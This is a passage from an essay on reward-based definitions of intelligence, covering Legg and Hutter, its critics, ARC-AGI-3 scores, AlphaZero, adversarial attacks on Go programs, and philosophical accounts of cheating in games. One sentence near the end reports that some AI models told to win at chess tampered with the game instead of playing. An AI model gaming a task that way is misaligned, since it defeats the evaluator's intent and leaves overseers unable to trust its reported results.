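| Aims at completion | Walking home; asking a stranger for directions | Writing a novel |
| Doesn't aim at completion | Walking for exercise | Two friends talking; a ramble on which the walker keeps finding new things to look for |

The right-hand column is the difficult one for a reward-based definition. If a goal exists but nobody has told the agent what it is, the case belongs on the left. Someone playing an unfamiliar game without the rules has a goal to discover, whereas the two friends have to work out what matters as they talk.

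### Weinbaum and Veitas's objections

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, argue that Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments covers only a late stage of intelligence. An agent, a goal and a world the agent can make sense of must all form before the agent can achieve anything, and Weinbaum and Veitas regard this process as intelligent too. They examine what the definition takes as given: the agent's boundary, the environment, the goal and the agent's abilities.

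Anyone who uses the formula must first decide what belongs to the agent and which actions and perceptions connect it to everything else. Weinbaum and Veitas object that such boundaries often form gradually, through self-organisation. When a few dozen people turn into a company, nobody can name the day it began to act as a unit. The formula can account for some of this if an agent already exists. A founder who brings the company together to earn more reward gets a higher score, but when cells grow into an animal there is no founder to score. Weinbaum and Veitas call the process intelligent because it involves "sense-making", in which a world of objects and relations takes shape. That is persuasive for a baby learning to tell its own hand from the blanket, but calling any self-organising network intelligent stretches the ordinary meaning of the word a long way.

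Weinbaum and Veitas write that the agent "cannot change the environment – only discover its behavior and respond". This is much the same mistake as Wang's, since only the environment's rules are fixed. The agent can still change the environment's state, for example by damming a river to make a lake. Weinbaum and Veitas accept that actions have effects within limits set in advance, but people also act within such limits, because they can't alter the laws of nature.

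They also hold that the definition excludes environments with other intelligent agents, because nobody can predict how such agents will respond without knowing their goals. However, the agents' behaviour can follow a law that nobody in the environment knows, and Υ includes worlds with any other agents that a program can simulate. Suppose a simulated neighbour at first has no preference between tea and coffee, but comes to like whatever the agent serves. The neighbour's goal then emerges through the interaction, which is the kind of case that Weinbaum and Veitas say is missing. The agent's reward could even depend on the neighbour's pleasure, but the rule that turns that pleasure into reward exists from the start, and the agent cannot replace it.

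Weinbaum and Veitas's objection about goals is stronger. They argue that defining a goal already defines a problem, while general intelligence starts earlier, with finding the problems to solve. They consider whether a "universal goal" that includes all others could repair the definition, and call the idea absurd, since a step towards some of its parts would be a step away from others. That conflict doesn't affect Υ, which doesn't require an agent to pursue every goal at once. If going left is rewarded in one environment and going right in another, the agent can try left once and see which environment it is in.

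But that answer relies on the agent learning from an outside reward which of two opposite goals it has. A student choosing a research topic may get no such reward. Until the student has some idea of what would be worth finding out, no result counts as success or failure. The formula measures how well the student would do after choosing a topic, but it measures the choice itself only if some reward already depends on choosing well.

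Their remaining complaint is that the definition starts with an agent that already has general abilities, although evolution and upbringing have to produce such agents. That is true, but it isn't a defect in a measure, because we can measure an agent's abilities without explaining how it acquired them.

These objections stem from an old philosophical puzzle. If all knowledge comes from experience, as David Hume held, a subject must already exist to have the experience. If that subject needs categories such as space and time to make sense of experience, as Immanuel Kant held, the origin of the categories needs explaining. Weinbaum and Veitas follow the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who started with neither subjects nor objects and asked how both could form together. They compare this to how babies, who say nothing clear at first, learn to talk.

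They accept that their own concept "can never be spoken of clearly". It gives no way to tell which of two agents is more intelligent, so it does badly on Carnap's test of exactness. But they offer it as an account of how intelligence comes about, to complement the existing concept. On that reading, Legg and Hutter can keep their formula but not the claim that it covers intelligence in general.

### Goertzel's doubts and revised definition

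Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has designed systems meant to become generally intelligent, had doubts about reward for a different reason. In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?* (2012), he accepts that prediction and reward are closely tied to intelligence in people and animals, but questions whether this holds for minds far above the human level. Such a mind might not experience time as a line from past to future, and prediction would then matter less to it. Maximising reward might be a habit of early minds that live with scarcity. Goertzel mentions the "intelligent" ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, and quotes Matt Mahoney, who thought that evolution, humanity and the internet already exceed a human brain in knowledge and computing power, but that none of them, except perhaps evolution, could be modelled as a learner that seeks reward.

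Goertzel calls these thoughts speculative, and they aren't evidence about any actual superintelligence. But under the formula, an ocean with no interest in reward would get a low score whatever it could do, like the child who dislikes marshmallows. Anyone who thinks that score is wrong needs another way to recognise the ocean as intelligent, and Goertzel doesn't offer one there.

Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, sets out a revised definition that keeps reward but separates the goal from the environment. A goal g is a rule that turns histories into rewards, so one environment can go with many goals. An agent's "pragmatic general intelligence" is

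Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g, T),

where the sum runs over environments μ, goals g and the lengths of time T that suit each goal. V is the reward that the agent can expect in that time. The weights ν and γ set how much each environment counts, and how much each goal counts within it. Legg and Hutter fix their weights by program length, but here the user chooses them, and can give kitchens and cooking more weight than abstract strings of symbols.

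A further version divides each result by the computing resources the agent used. An agent that achieves 0.8 with 4 units of computation gets 0.2, while one that achieves 0.6 with 2 units gets 0.3. Goertzel also measures an agent's breadth by how evenly its success is spread across contexts. With four contexts of equal weight, an agent that does equally well in all four has a breadth of 2 bits. One that owes 97 per cent of its success to a single context, and 1 per cent to each of the others, has a breadth of about 0.24 bits. Only the proportions matter, so an agent that does equally badly in all four also has a breadth of 2 bits.

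The new formula is closer to practical concerns, but the goal still comes from outside, as an extra input alongside the agent's observations and rewards. Goertzel presents the formula as a measure of skill in achieving goals, and holds that no single number or list of numbers can measure intelligence as a whole, which is open-ended. He proposes joy, growth and choice as further aspects, with joy as the persistence of patterns over time and growth as the creation of new ones. These are much less exact, since they depend heavily on what counts as a pattern. He also rejects the idea that real general intelligences maximise one utility function, and expects that an advanced system will need to revise its own goals. His position is therefore close to that of Weinbaum, whose later thesis on open-ended intelligence he praises.

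### Learning without a final solution

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the habit of treating learning as the search for a solution to a task. Researchers typically expect an agent that learns backgammon or Go to play a vast number of games until it plays as well as possible, after which it can stop learning. They usually model a task as a Markov decision process, which always has at least one best policy that is deterministic and needs no memory. This encourages them to look for methods guaranteed to find such a policy.

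Abel and colleagues suggest treating learning as adaptation, in which an agent keeps improving and need not reach a final solution. They find support in Sutton and Barto's textbook, where an agent is "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives" whether or not it ever reaches a maximum. They leave open how to evaluate such an agent, or measure its progress, when there is no best solution to compare it with.

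This criticism is milder than Weinbaum and Veitas's, because an agent can adapt forever to a reward that never changes, and because "improving" presupposes a standard by which later behaviour is better than earlier behaviour. The criticism applies more to research practice than to Legg and Hutter's formula, which scores a policy whether or not its behaviour ever stops changing. Abel and colleagues list open-ended goals among the alternatives to ordinary reward that they want the field to consider, but they don't develop the idea.

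### Rewards for learning something new

One way defenders of reward can answer the critics is with Legg and Hutter's point that anything may cause reward. For example, an environment could contain a simulated friend and reward the agent for replies that hold the friend's interest. That interest might shift from jokes to illness halfway through the conversation. The agent wouldn't know the rule in advance and would have to notice the shift, as people do.

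The other answer is to reward learning itself. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation*, Schmidhuber (2010) proposes rewarding a learner whenever it finds a shorter way to store what it has observed. If it notices a pattern that lets it store 1,000 bits of observations in 300, its reward is 700. Once the learner knows the pattern, observing it again brings no reward, and neither does pure noise, which can't be compressed. The learner therefore turns to whatever it can currently get better at. Its particular goals keep changing while the rule for reward stays the same, and Schmidhuber uses this to explain science, art and jokes.

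An agent rewarded for compression sets itself problems that nobody gave it, which refutes the claim that a fixed reward allows only fixed goals. But the critics are partly right, because someone still chose compression as the standard in advance. The agent can never conclude that a discovery wasn't worth making, though a person can. For example, someone may give up an absorbing problem to look after a sick parent, and later think that this mattered more. We could add a reward for looking after parents, but the theory becomes trivial if we add whatever reward a behaviour requires.

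Schmidhuber's reward also doesn't fit into Legg and Hutter's formula as it stands. Their environments receive only the agent's actions, while the saving in bits happens inside the agent. Two agents that act alike but learn different amounts would have to get different rewards, but the environment would have no information to distinguish them. Curiosity can still help an agent collect reward under the formula, but the score can't count curiosity itself.

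### Searching for novelty in a maze

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2011) tested how well a search works when it ignores its goal. They evolved neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. Each network had one timed run, and the best were then copied with small random changes. In one version, "best" meant finishing the run closest to the exit. In the other, it meant finishing far from where other robots had finished, so a robot that reached an unvisited dead end did well even if that took it away from the exit.

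The harder of the two mazes had dead ends that were close to the exit but walled off from it. Selecting robots for closeness to the exit filled these dead ends with robots, and only 3 of 40 attempts produced one that got out. Selecting for novelty succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts and selecting at random in 4, so rewarding progress towards the goal was no better than random selection. In the easier maze, selecting for novelty needed about 18,000 trial runs on average, while selecting for closeness needed about 56,000.

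The advantage of searching for novelty depended on the setting. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could earn novelty by wandering into unlimited empty space. Searching for novelty then succeeded in 5 of 100 attempts and searching for closeness to the goal in 2 of 100, which is no real difference. Searching for novelty is useful when the number of possible new behaviors is limited and some of them lead to useful results.

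In a later book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman argued more generally that the steps towards an ambitious goal often don't resemble it. The inventors of vacuum tubes, for example, weren't trying to build computers. This is a strong argument against rewarding apparent progress, but a weaker one against defining intelligence by reward, because Lehman and Stanley still judged both methods by whether a robot reached the exit. Legg and Hutter's measure likewise counts only the total reward, however indirect the route to it. Novelty search also maximised a number, although what counted as new changed with every run.

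### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness without mentioning goals. They consider a system that produces a series of things, such as designs, proofs or moves, and an observer who studies them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting the thing that appears at time T, after studying everything up to time t. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are both

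- novel, so that for any fixed t, the error ℓ(t, T) keeps reaching new heights as T increases; and
- learnable, so that for any fixed T, the error falls as t increases.

Television static remains unpredictable however long someone studies it, so it isn't learnable. A textbook is learnable, but it eventually stops surprising its reader. A research community can be learnable and keep producing surprises, at least for an outsider with enough patience and memory to follow it.

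This makes open-endedness measurable in principle, but being open-ended is not the same as having no goal in advance. Hughes and colleagues count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended, within its narrow domain, although its aim was always to win. Conversely, two old friends may keep changing what their conversation is about and never surprise anyone who knows them. The definition therefore can't be used to decide whether reward is adequate for activity whose standards change.

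Systems built since then show the same separation. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own program and keeps an archive of earlier versions, including poor ones. It can start again from any of them. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on a set of real programming tasks rose from 20 to 50 per cent, while a version without the archive improved far less. This agrees with the maze experiments, but the programming tasks supplied the goal throughout.

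*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to choosing its own goals. A language model writes new simulated tasks for a robot, together with the code that rewards it, and a second check rejects tasks that aren't interestingly different from earlier ones. The goals therefore appear during the activity, but the standard for "interesting" comes from a language model that learned it from human writing.

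### Games that do not state their goals

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games in which players have to work out what they are supposed to do. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can take a handful of actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. The games have no instructions or words, and the first level of each serves as a tutorial. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) lists "goal-setting" as one of the four abilities the games test, along with exploration, modelling and planning.

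Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two people had completed without having seen them before. The score for a level is roughly (h/a)², where a is the number of actions the player took and h is the number a good human player took. A program that needs 20 actions where the human needed 10 gets 25 per cent, and one that needs 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. Thinking does not lower the score and the game waits for the player, so the test shares Legg and Hutter's assumption that only steps matter.

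When the test appeared in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5 per cent. By July the best official score was 7.78 per cent, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent in September with the standard set-up, which lets a model carry its own notes forward, and 99.9 per cent with one that also preserves its earlier reasoning. The model used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of the levels. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the later results in this table. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100 per cent.

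| Model | Standard set-up | Earlier reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (by December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (by December) | 81.2% | – |

These scores come from games that the developers hadn't seen. Scores on the 25 public games mean less, since those games are easier and anyone can prepare for them. NVIDIA (2026), for example, raised Claude Opus 5's score on the public games from 30 to 100 per cent by placing it inside a larger agent system.

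The difference between the two columns suggests that memory was a bigger obstacle than finding the goal, because the goals were equally hidden in both set-ups. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from preserving its reasoning and condensing long histories. The visual form of the games was probably another obstacle. *DiG-bench* (2026) presents five games with similar logic that use short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 per cent on the original test, cleared every level of these games without being told the rules. The comparison is rough because the text versions weren't exact copies. Not knowing the rules can still be a serious handicap. In another *DiG-bench* comparison, Gemini beat 7 of 8 levels with the rules and 2 of 8 without them.

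The successful systems behave somewhat like experimenters. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules, and keeps files of the guesses it has confirmed or ruled out. It used an open model on a single graphics card, without internet access, and scored 75.56 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard.

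ARC Prize describes the games as rewarding "the ability to set your own goals when the objective isn't clear". Players set themselves intermediate goals, such as finding out what a coloured block does, but the objective of each level existed before anyone played it. *Memento 3* (2026) represents a level as having a fixed set of winning states, and the official instructions tell a model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. Legg and Hutter could include such a game in their sum unchanged, as an environment that gives no reward until the player completes a level. The scores therefore show that current AI can discover hidden goals quickly, but they don't measure how it handles goals that don't exist yet, which Weinbaum and Veitas were asking about.

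The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a related distinction in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He calls the result impressive but expects the best performance where answers can be checked and many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. The ARC Prize Foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, may bear more directly on this. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe it as a planned test of open-ended innovation, and Faisal reports that it should appear in early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas. Its designers will have to decide how to score an idea they haven't thought of themselves. If they fix the criteria beforehand, they will again be testing the pursuit of a hidden goal, but if judges decide afterwards, an agent's score will depend partly on what its work leads the judges to value.

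## Whether reward maximisation describes chess and Go

In chess and Go, both players know before the first move what counts as success, and the other assumptions behind reward-based definitions seem to hold too. The players take turns, and the position doesn't change while one of them thinks. The number of possible moves is finite. The game-playing program AlphaZero used 4,672 labels to cover every possible chess move and 362 to cover every Go move, one for each point on the board and one for passing (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Every game ends, a single number records the result, and the next game starts from a fresh board. Nothing on the board can damage the player. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), games suit a first study of intelligence better than the whole of reality because their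 rules limit their scope.

### Deep Blue's score

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Legg and Hutter conclude that its universal intelligence is very low. Chess is one environment in their sum, and the formula multiplies Deep Blue's high value there by the weight 2^(−K).

Suppose, generously, that the shortest program for the rules, the opponent and the result is 200 bits long, the length of 25 letters of text. The weight is then 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, and even perfect chess can't add more than that to the score. An agent that earns 0.01 more than Deep Blue in a single environment with a 20-bit program gains 0.01 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻⁸, which is more than 10⁵² times as much as perfect chess can add.

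Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below the simplest of their learning agents, which only keeps a table of past rewards. The learner would lose every game against Deep Blue, but it can exploit simple regularities in many environments where Deep Blue can do nothing useful. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

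This agrees with the ordinary view of specialist machines, but skill at chess adds almost nothing to anyone's score, including Kasparov's. He outranks Deep Blue only because of everything else he can do. Within chess, the formula also gives most of the weight to opponents that play perfectly, at random or by some other simple rule, because short programs can describe them. K ignores running time, so a perfect opponent needs only a short program that searches every continuation to the end. A program that reproduced an average club player's habits and mistakes would be far longer.

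### How AIXI would learn chess from results

Hutter worked out how his ideal agent AIXI would approach such games. The reward is 0 until the end, then 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the agent knew the rules and faced a perfect opponent, maximising expected reward would lead it to play minimax, the standard strategy of game theory. It would choose each move to achieve

max min max min … V(whole game),

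where each "max" is over the agent's own moves, each "min" is over the opponent's replies, and V is the final result.

AIXI has to learn the rules of chess by playing. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter expects it to lose every game at first and to make many illegal moves. If an illegal move loses at once, AIXI quickly learns which moves are legal, and so learns most of the rules. Next it learns which positions are lost, then which positions lead to those, and so on backwards. It can then delay defeat, though it doesn't yet know what winning is. Hutter remarks that avoiding checkmate for 20, 30 or 40 moves against a master is already an achievement. Eventually AIXI wins a game by luck, or guesses from the symmetry of the game that checkmating the opponent will earn a reward. Once it has the complete rules, it works out that minimax is the best strategy and beats every grandmaster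 from then on.

Hutter also estimated how much feedback this would take. A game with three equally likely results supplies at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits of information, so the number of games needed grows at least in proportion to the complexity of the rules. The 200 bits assumed above would take at least 127 games. Hutter called this estimate far too optimistic, because a beginner expects to lose and learns little from another loss. If AIXI wins one game in a hundred and loses the rest, each result supplies about 0.08 bits, and 200 bits take about 2,500 games. A teacher could speed this up by marking roughly the better half of the agent's moves as good and the rest as bad. At one bit a move, five games of 40 moves would supply 200 bits.

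These figures cover only discovering the rules. Once AIXI knows them, it plays perfectly because it has unlimited computing power. A programmer can write the rules into a real program in an afternoon, so the program's difficulty is choosing moves, because nobody can compute the best one.

Even in chess and Go, the way the reward adds up can change how an agent plays. Hutter pointed out that if two players play a fixed total number of moves, instead of a fixed number of games, the stronger one should try to win quickly and the weaker one should drag each game out.

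### AlphaZero's single reward

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and returns a probability p(a) for each move a, and a value v, which estimates the final result. The search explores continuations, mostly along moves with high probability, and averages the values it reaches. In training, AlphaZero played against itself and ran 800 simulated continuations before each move. Each game produced a result z of 1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

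(z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large connection weights, where π(a) is the share of the search that went to move a. The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred.

The network started from random settings and used no human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, then tested the copies in 100-game matches against strong programs.

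| Game | Training time | Games of self-play | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while searching far fewer positions, about 80,000 a second compared with about 70 million. During training, it also discovered the 12 most popular human openings on its own.

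In "Reward is enough", Silver and colleagues treat AlphaZero as a small example of their whole argument. Earlier Go researchers had used separate methods for openings, shapes, tactics and endgames, and had found it hard to fit them together. AlphaZero received a single reward, at the end of the game, and acquired all these skills as a working whole. It also learned to play safe when ahead, because it got nothing extra for winning by a large margin. Suppose one move leads to a narrow win 95 per cent of the time and another leads to a crushing win 90 per cent of the time. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the moves' values are 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, so the program chooses the first. In chess, the same method produced different skills, such as keeping the king safe. Silver and colleagues accept that these examples are far narrower than the environments of animals.

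AlphaZero is good evidence that a reward for winning can produce many skills that nobody rewarded separately. How much it started with is disputed. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that DeepMind overstated the extent to which it learned from a blank slate. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report that they supplied a network structured to match the board, the typical number of legal moves, and the exact rules, which the search used to simulate future positions. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2020), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues removed the most important of these aids, the rules used to simulate future positions. Their program, MuZero, learned its own model of how each game works and still matched AlphaZero, though it needed a list of the legal moves in the current position.

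Another test is whether people can learn from what AlphaZero discovered. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the network's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to ideas about play. They kept a pattern only if it could improve a weaker network and was rare in human games. Four leading grandmasters tried positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then all did better on new positions of the same kinds. Four players are too few for a precise estimate, and practice may explain part of the gain because all of them saw the answers. Still, the result supports the claim that reward led AlphaZero to general ideas about chess, including some that people lacked, and not just to memorised moves.

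### Strong chess without a reward for winning

The same level of skill doesn't require learning from reward. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which gave them about 15 billion examples. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to reproduce these estimates. The network played no games during training and chose its moves without looking ahead. It was rated 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs.

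This result is consistent with Legg and Hutter's definition, which doesn't depend on how an agent learned, but it counts against any claim that an agent must be trained on reward to become good at a demanding game. It also doesn't show that chess skill can arise without any pursuit of wins, because Stockfish searches for winning lines, and its own network learned partly from the games of Leela Chess Zero, a program that trained by self-play.

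The network's mistakes also show that chess fits the loop a little less neatly than it seems to. A player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, but the board doesn't show whether a position has occurred before. The network's input was only the current position, so it could allow a draw by repetition while winning. It also sometimes switched between several winning moves without finishing the game, and in those cases the researchers let Stockfish choose among them. AlphaZero avoids the first problem because its input includes the last eight positions and a count of repetitions.

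### Skill in a closed game

AlphaZero supports a claim about intelligence in general only if the rest of the world resembles a board game in the relevant respects. Landgrebe and Smith think it doesn't. Their 2026 essay discusses the theorem, often cited in favour of neural networks, that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. They object that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right network, doesn't cover inputs outside that range, and assumes that the function is stable.

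Two of these difficulties don't arise in chess and Go. Each position has a fixed correct result under best play, and all future positions will use the same pieces and board. Finding a good network is also easier than usual, because a program can generate as many practice games as the computing budget allows. A nurse calming a frightened patient has none of these advantages. Success at Go is therefore little evidence that a machine could learn to nurse, though these differences don't show that it couldn't.

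Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives a different reason for caution. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have acquired the skill with general abilities, such as planning and learning from books. People therefore take good chess as a sign of intelligence, but this inference fails for machines because they can reach the same skill by shortcuts. Researchers once hoped that a chess champion would have to think as people do, but they learned little about human thought from Deep Blue.

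Chollet argues that developers can "buy" skill in two ways: by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying unlimited training data. The extreme case is a program that stores a good action for each of an enormous number of situations and responds to a new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. With enough stored situations, it could master any video game, but it would be no better at anything else. Chollet also cites OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, non-champion players found ways to beat it reliably. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

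AlphaZero had far more practice than any person. Someone who played 50 games of chess a day for 30 years would play about 550,000, one eightieth of the 44 million AlphaZero played in training. But its chess training used at most 700,000 × 4,096, or about 2.9 billion, positions, and chess has very roughly 10⁴⁴ legal ones. Nearly every position in the middle of a new game is therefore absent from its training, so AlphaZero has to generalise rather than look up stored positions, though it generalises only within chess.

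Chollet proposes to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience, and has since helped to create tests such as ARC-AGI-3 for this purpose. Legg and Hutter largely agree with him about Deep Blue, since under their formula skill in one environment earns only that environment's tiny weight. However, their formula makes no deduction for built-in knowledge. Leike and Hutter described a table of AIXI's first actions that would score close to the maximum, even though all of its skill would be built in.

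Changing a game's rules tests how far a skill extends. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) reports one critic's complaint that AlphaGo's successors can't cope with variations of a game without more training. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues did that training for nine variants of chess, including one without castling, in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020). AlphaZero learned all nine, but the researchers had to train a new network from scratch for each, whereas Kasparov could start playing at once. The training method is therefore much more general than any single trained network. In *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, Lyre (2019) regards the method as a remarkable step towards general AI, but one that is clearly limited because someone must specify the target in advance.

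AlphaZero's approach has now worked on problems outside board games, although Chollet wrote in 2019 that, as far as he knew, it had found no use there. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor used the approach to discover faster ways of multiplying matrices. AlphaProof, which learned to write computer-checked proofs, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. But in both cases the developers first turned the problem into something like a game, with a fixed set of moves and an automatic check for success, so these results aren't evidence about settings that lack such a check.

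### Attacks on Go programs

A program can win nearly every match without having mastered the game, even a closed one. Tony Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained another program solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo, and let it use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker won over 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

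The attacker beats KataGo without playing Go well, and amateurs can beat the attacker. Its best-known trick is to let KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring from outside and capture it. KataGo rates its own position as winning until it is almost too late. The attacker can win even when KataGo's search makes ten million visits to positions before each move, so more calculation doesn't remove the weakness. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

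The usual way of training explains how such a gap can survive. Suppose that the ring appears in one game of self-play in 100,000, and that KataGo loses all of those games. Its overall win rate falls by a thousandth of a percentage point, so training does little to correct the fault. An opponent who can bring about the ring at will can then beat KataGo almost every time. This supports Landgrebe and Smith's warning that a small error in training guarantees nothing once the distribution of cases changes, which happened here even though the rules of Go stayed the same.

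KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from the attack. Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). They adapted an earlier attacker to a May 2024 version of KataGo, and the attacker won 56 per cent of games even when KataGo's search made 65,536 visits per move. The original attack had won more often against an undefended KataGo, so the training had helped. They also trained attacker and defender against each other for nine rounds, after which a new attacker won 81 per cent of games. A program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, lost 78 per cent of its games. Most of the effective new attacks were again versions of the ring.

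These experiments count against the assumption that training on a reward produces an agent that maximises it. Go has an exact reward, perfect information and unlimited practice, yet very strong programs still had a serious weakness. The experiments don't count against reward as a definition of success, since KataGo was failing to get the available reward. The attacker was also a success for reward-based training, because it found a flaw that human players had not exploited.

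The results also make it harder to rank players by a single number. KataGo beats every human champion, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker. Which of them is best depends on how much weight each opponent is given, just as a universal intelligence score depends on how much weight each environment is given.

### What a player wants

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagined teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who doesn't want to learn but loves candy. The adult offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for each weekly game and another 50 cents' worth for a win, and always plays so that winning is difficult but not impossible. The child therefore plays to win. But as long as candy is the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if it can do so successfully.

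MacIntyre hoped that the child would later come to value things that only chess and similar games offer, such as a special kind of analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity. He called these goods "internal" to the practice. Candy, money and fame are "external", because people can get them in other ways. A child who plays for the internal goods can't get them by cheating.

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits treated following the rules as part of the purpose of playing a game. He defined playing a game as trying to bring about some state of affairs using only permitted means, where the rules forbid more efficient means and the players accept the rules just because they make the activity possible. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but wants to get it there with a club. In Suits's view, a chess player who moves a piece while the opponent is looking away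 can't really win, because one can win only within the rules.

C. Thi Nguyen, in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), distinguished "achievement play", in which the player values winning, from "striving play", in which the player temporarily takes on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. One of Nguyen's examples is the party game Twister, where falling over is fun, but only if everyone is really trying not to. A striving player uses the score to choose every move but doesn't play for the sake of the score, and so can lose, enjoy the evening and have no regrets.

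A defender of reward can reply that the environment enforces the rules. AlphaZero never makes an illegal move because the program sets the probability of all such moves to zero. Hutter considered the harder case of a robot arm that could move the wrong piece or knock over the board, and suggested treating any illegal move as a loss. One can also build honesty into the reward by giving 1 for a fair win and 0 for any other.

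Each of these replies works for some purposes. To measure skill at chess, it is enough to exclude illegal moves, and it doesn't matter whether a player competes for candy or for love of the game. But a program that is unable to cheat hasn't accepted a rule against cheating, and we can't infer from its legal play what it would do if it were able to cheat.

A penalty deters cheating only if it is large enough and someone notices the offence. Suppose a win earns the child one portion of candy, and the child wins 30 per cent of games honestly but would win all of them by cheating. If the child is caught one time in five and gets no candy when caught, cheating yields 0.8 portions on average, minus a fifth of the penalty. Honest play yields 0.3, so cheating is more rewarding unless the penalty is more than 2.5 portions. If the child gets better at cheating and is caught only one time in twenty,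 the penalty has to exceed 13 portions. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some AI models, when told to win against a strong chess program, tampered with the game instead of outplaying their opponent.

Rewarding only fair wins comes closest to MacIntyre's mature player and suits achievement play well. It suits striving play less well, because the striving player tries to win for the sake of the struggle. One could reward the struggle instead, but an agent that maximised this reward might hold back whenever it was ahead to keep the game close, and would then no longer be trying to win. A better model gives the player a lasting preference for absorbing games and a temporary goal of winning, adopted to satisfy that preference. A reward that depends on the whole evening of play could rank some evenings above others, but it would not explain why pursuing the temporary goal wholeheartedly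 is part of what makes them good.

This is a minor omission in Legg and Hutter's definition, since they set out to measure ability, not motives. It matters more when reward is used to explain human intelligence. People spend years thinking about chess, and the result of the game explains their individual moves much better than it explains why they play at all. Lyre raises the related question of whether AlphaGo's moves have any meaning for AlphaGo. On Suits's definition, answering it would also require considering whether the program can accept a rule for the sake of the game.

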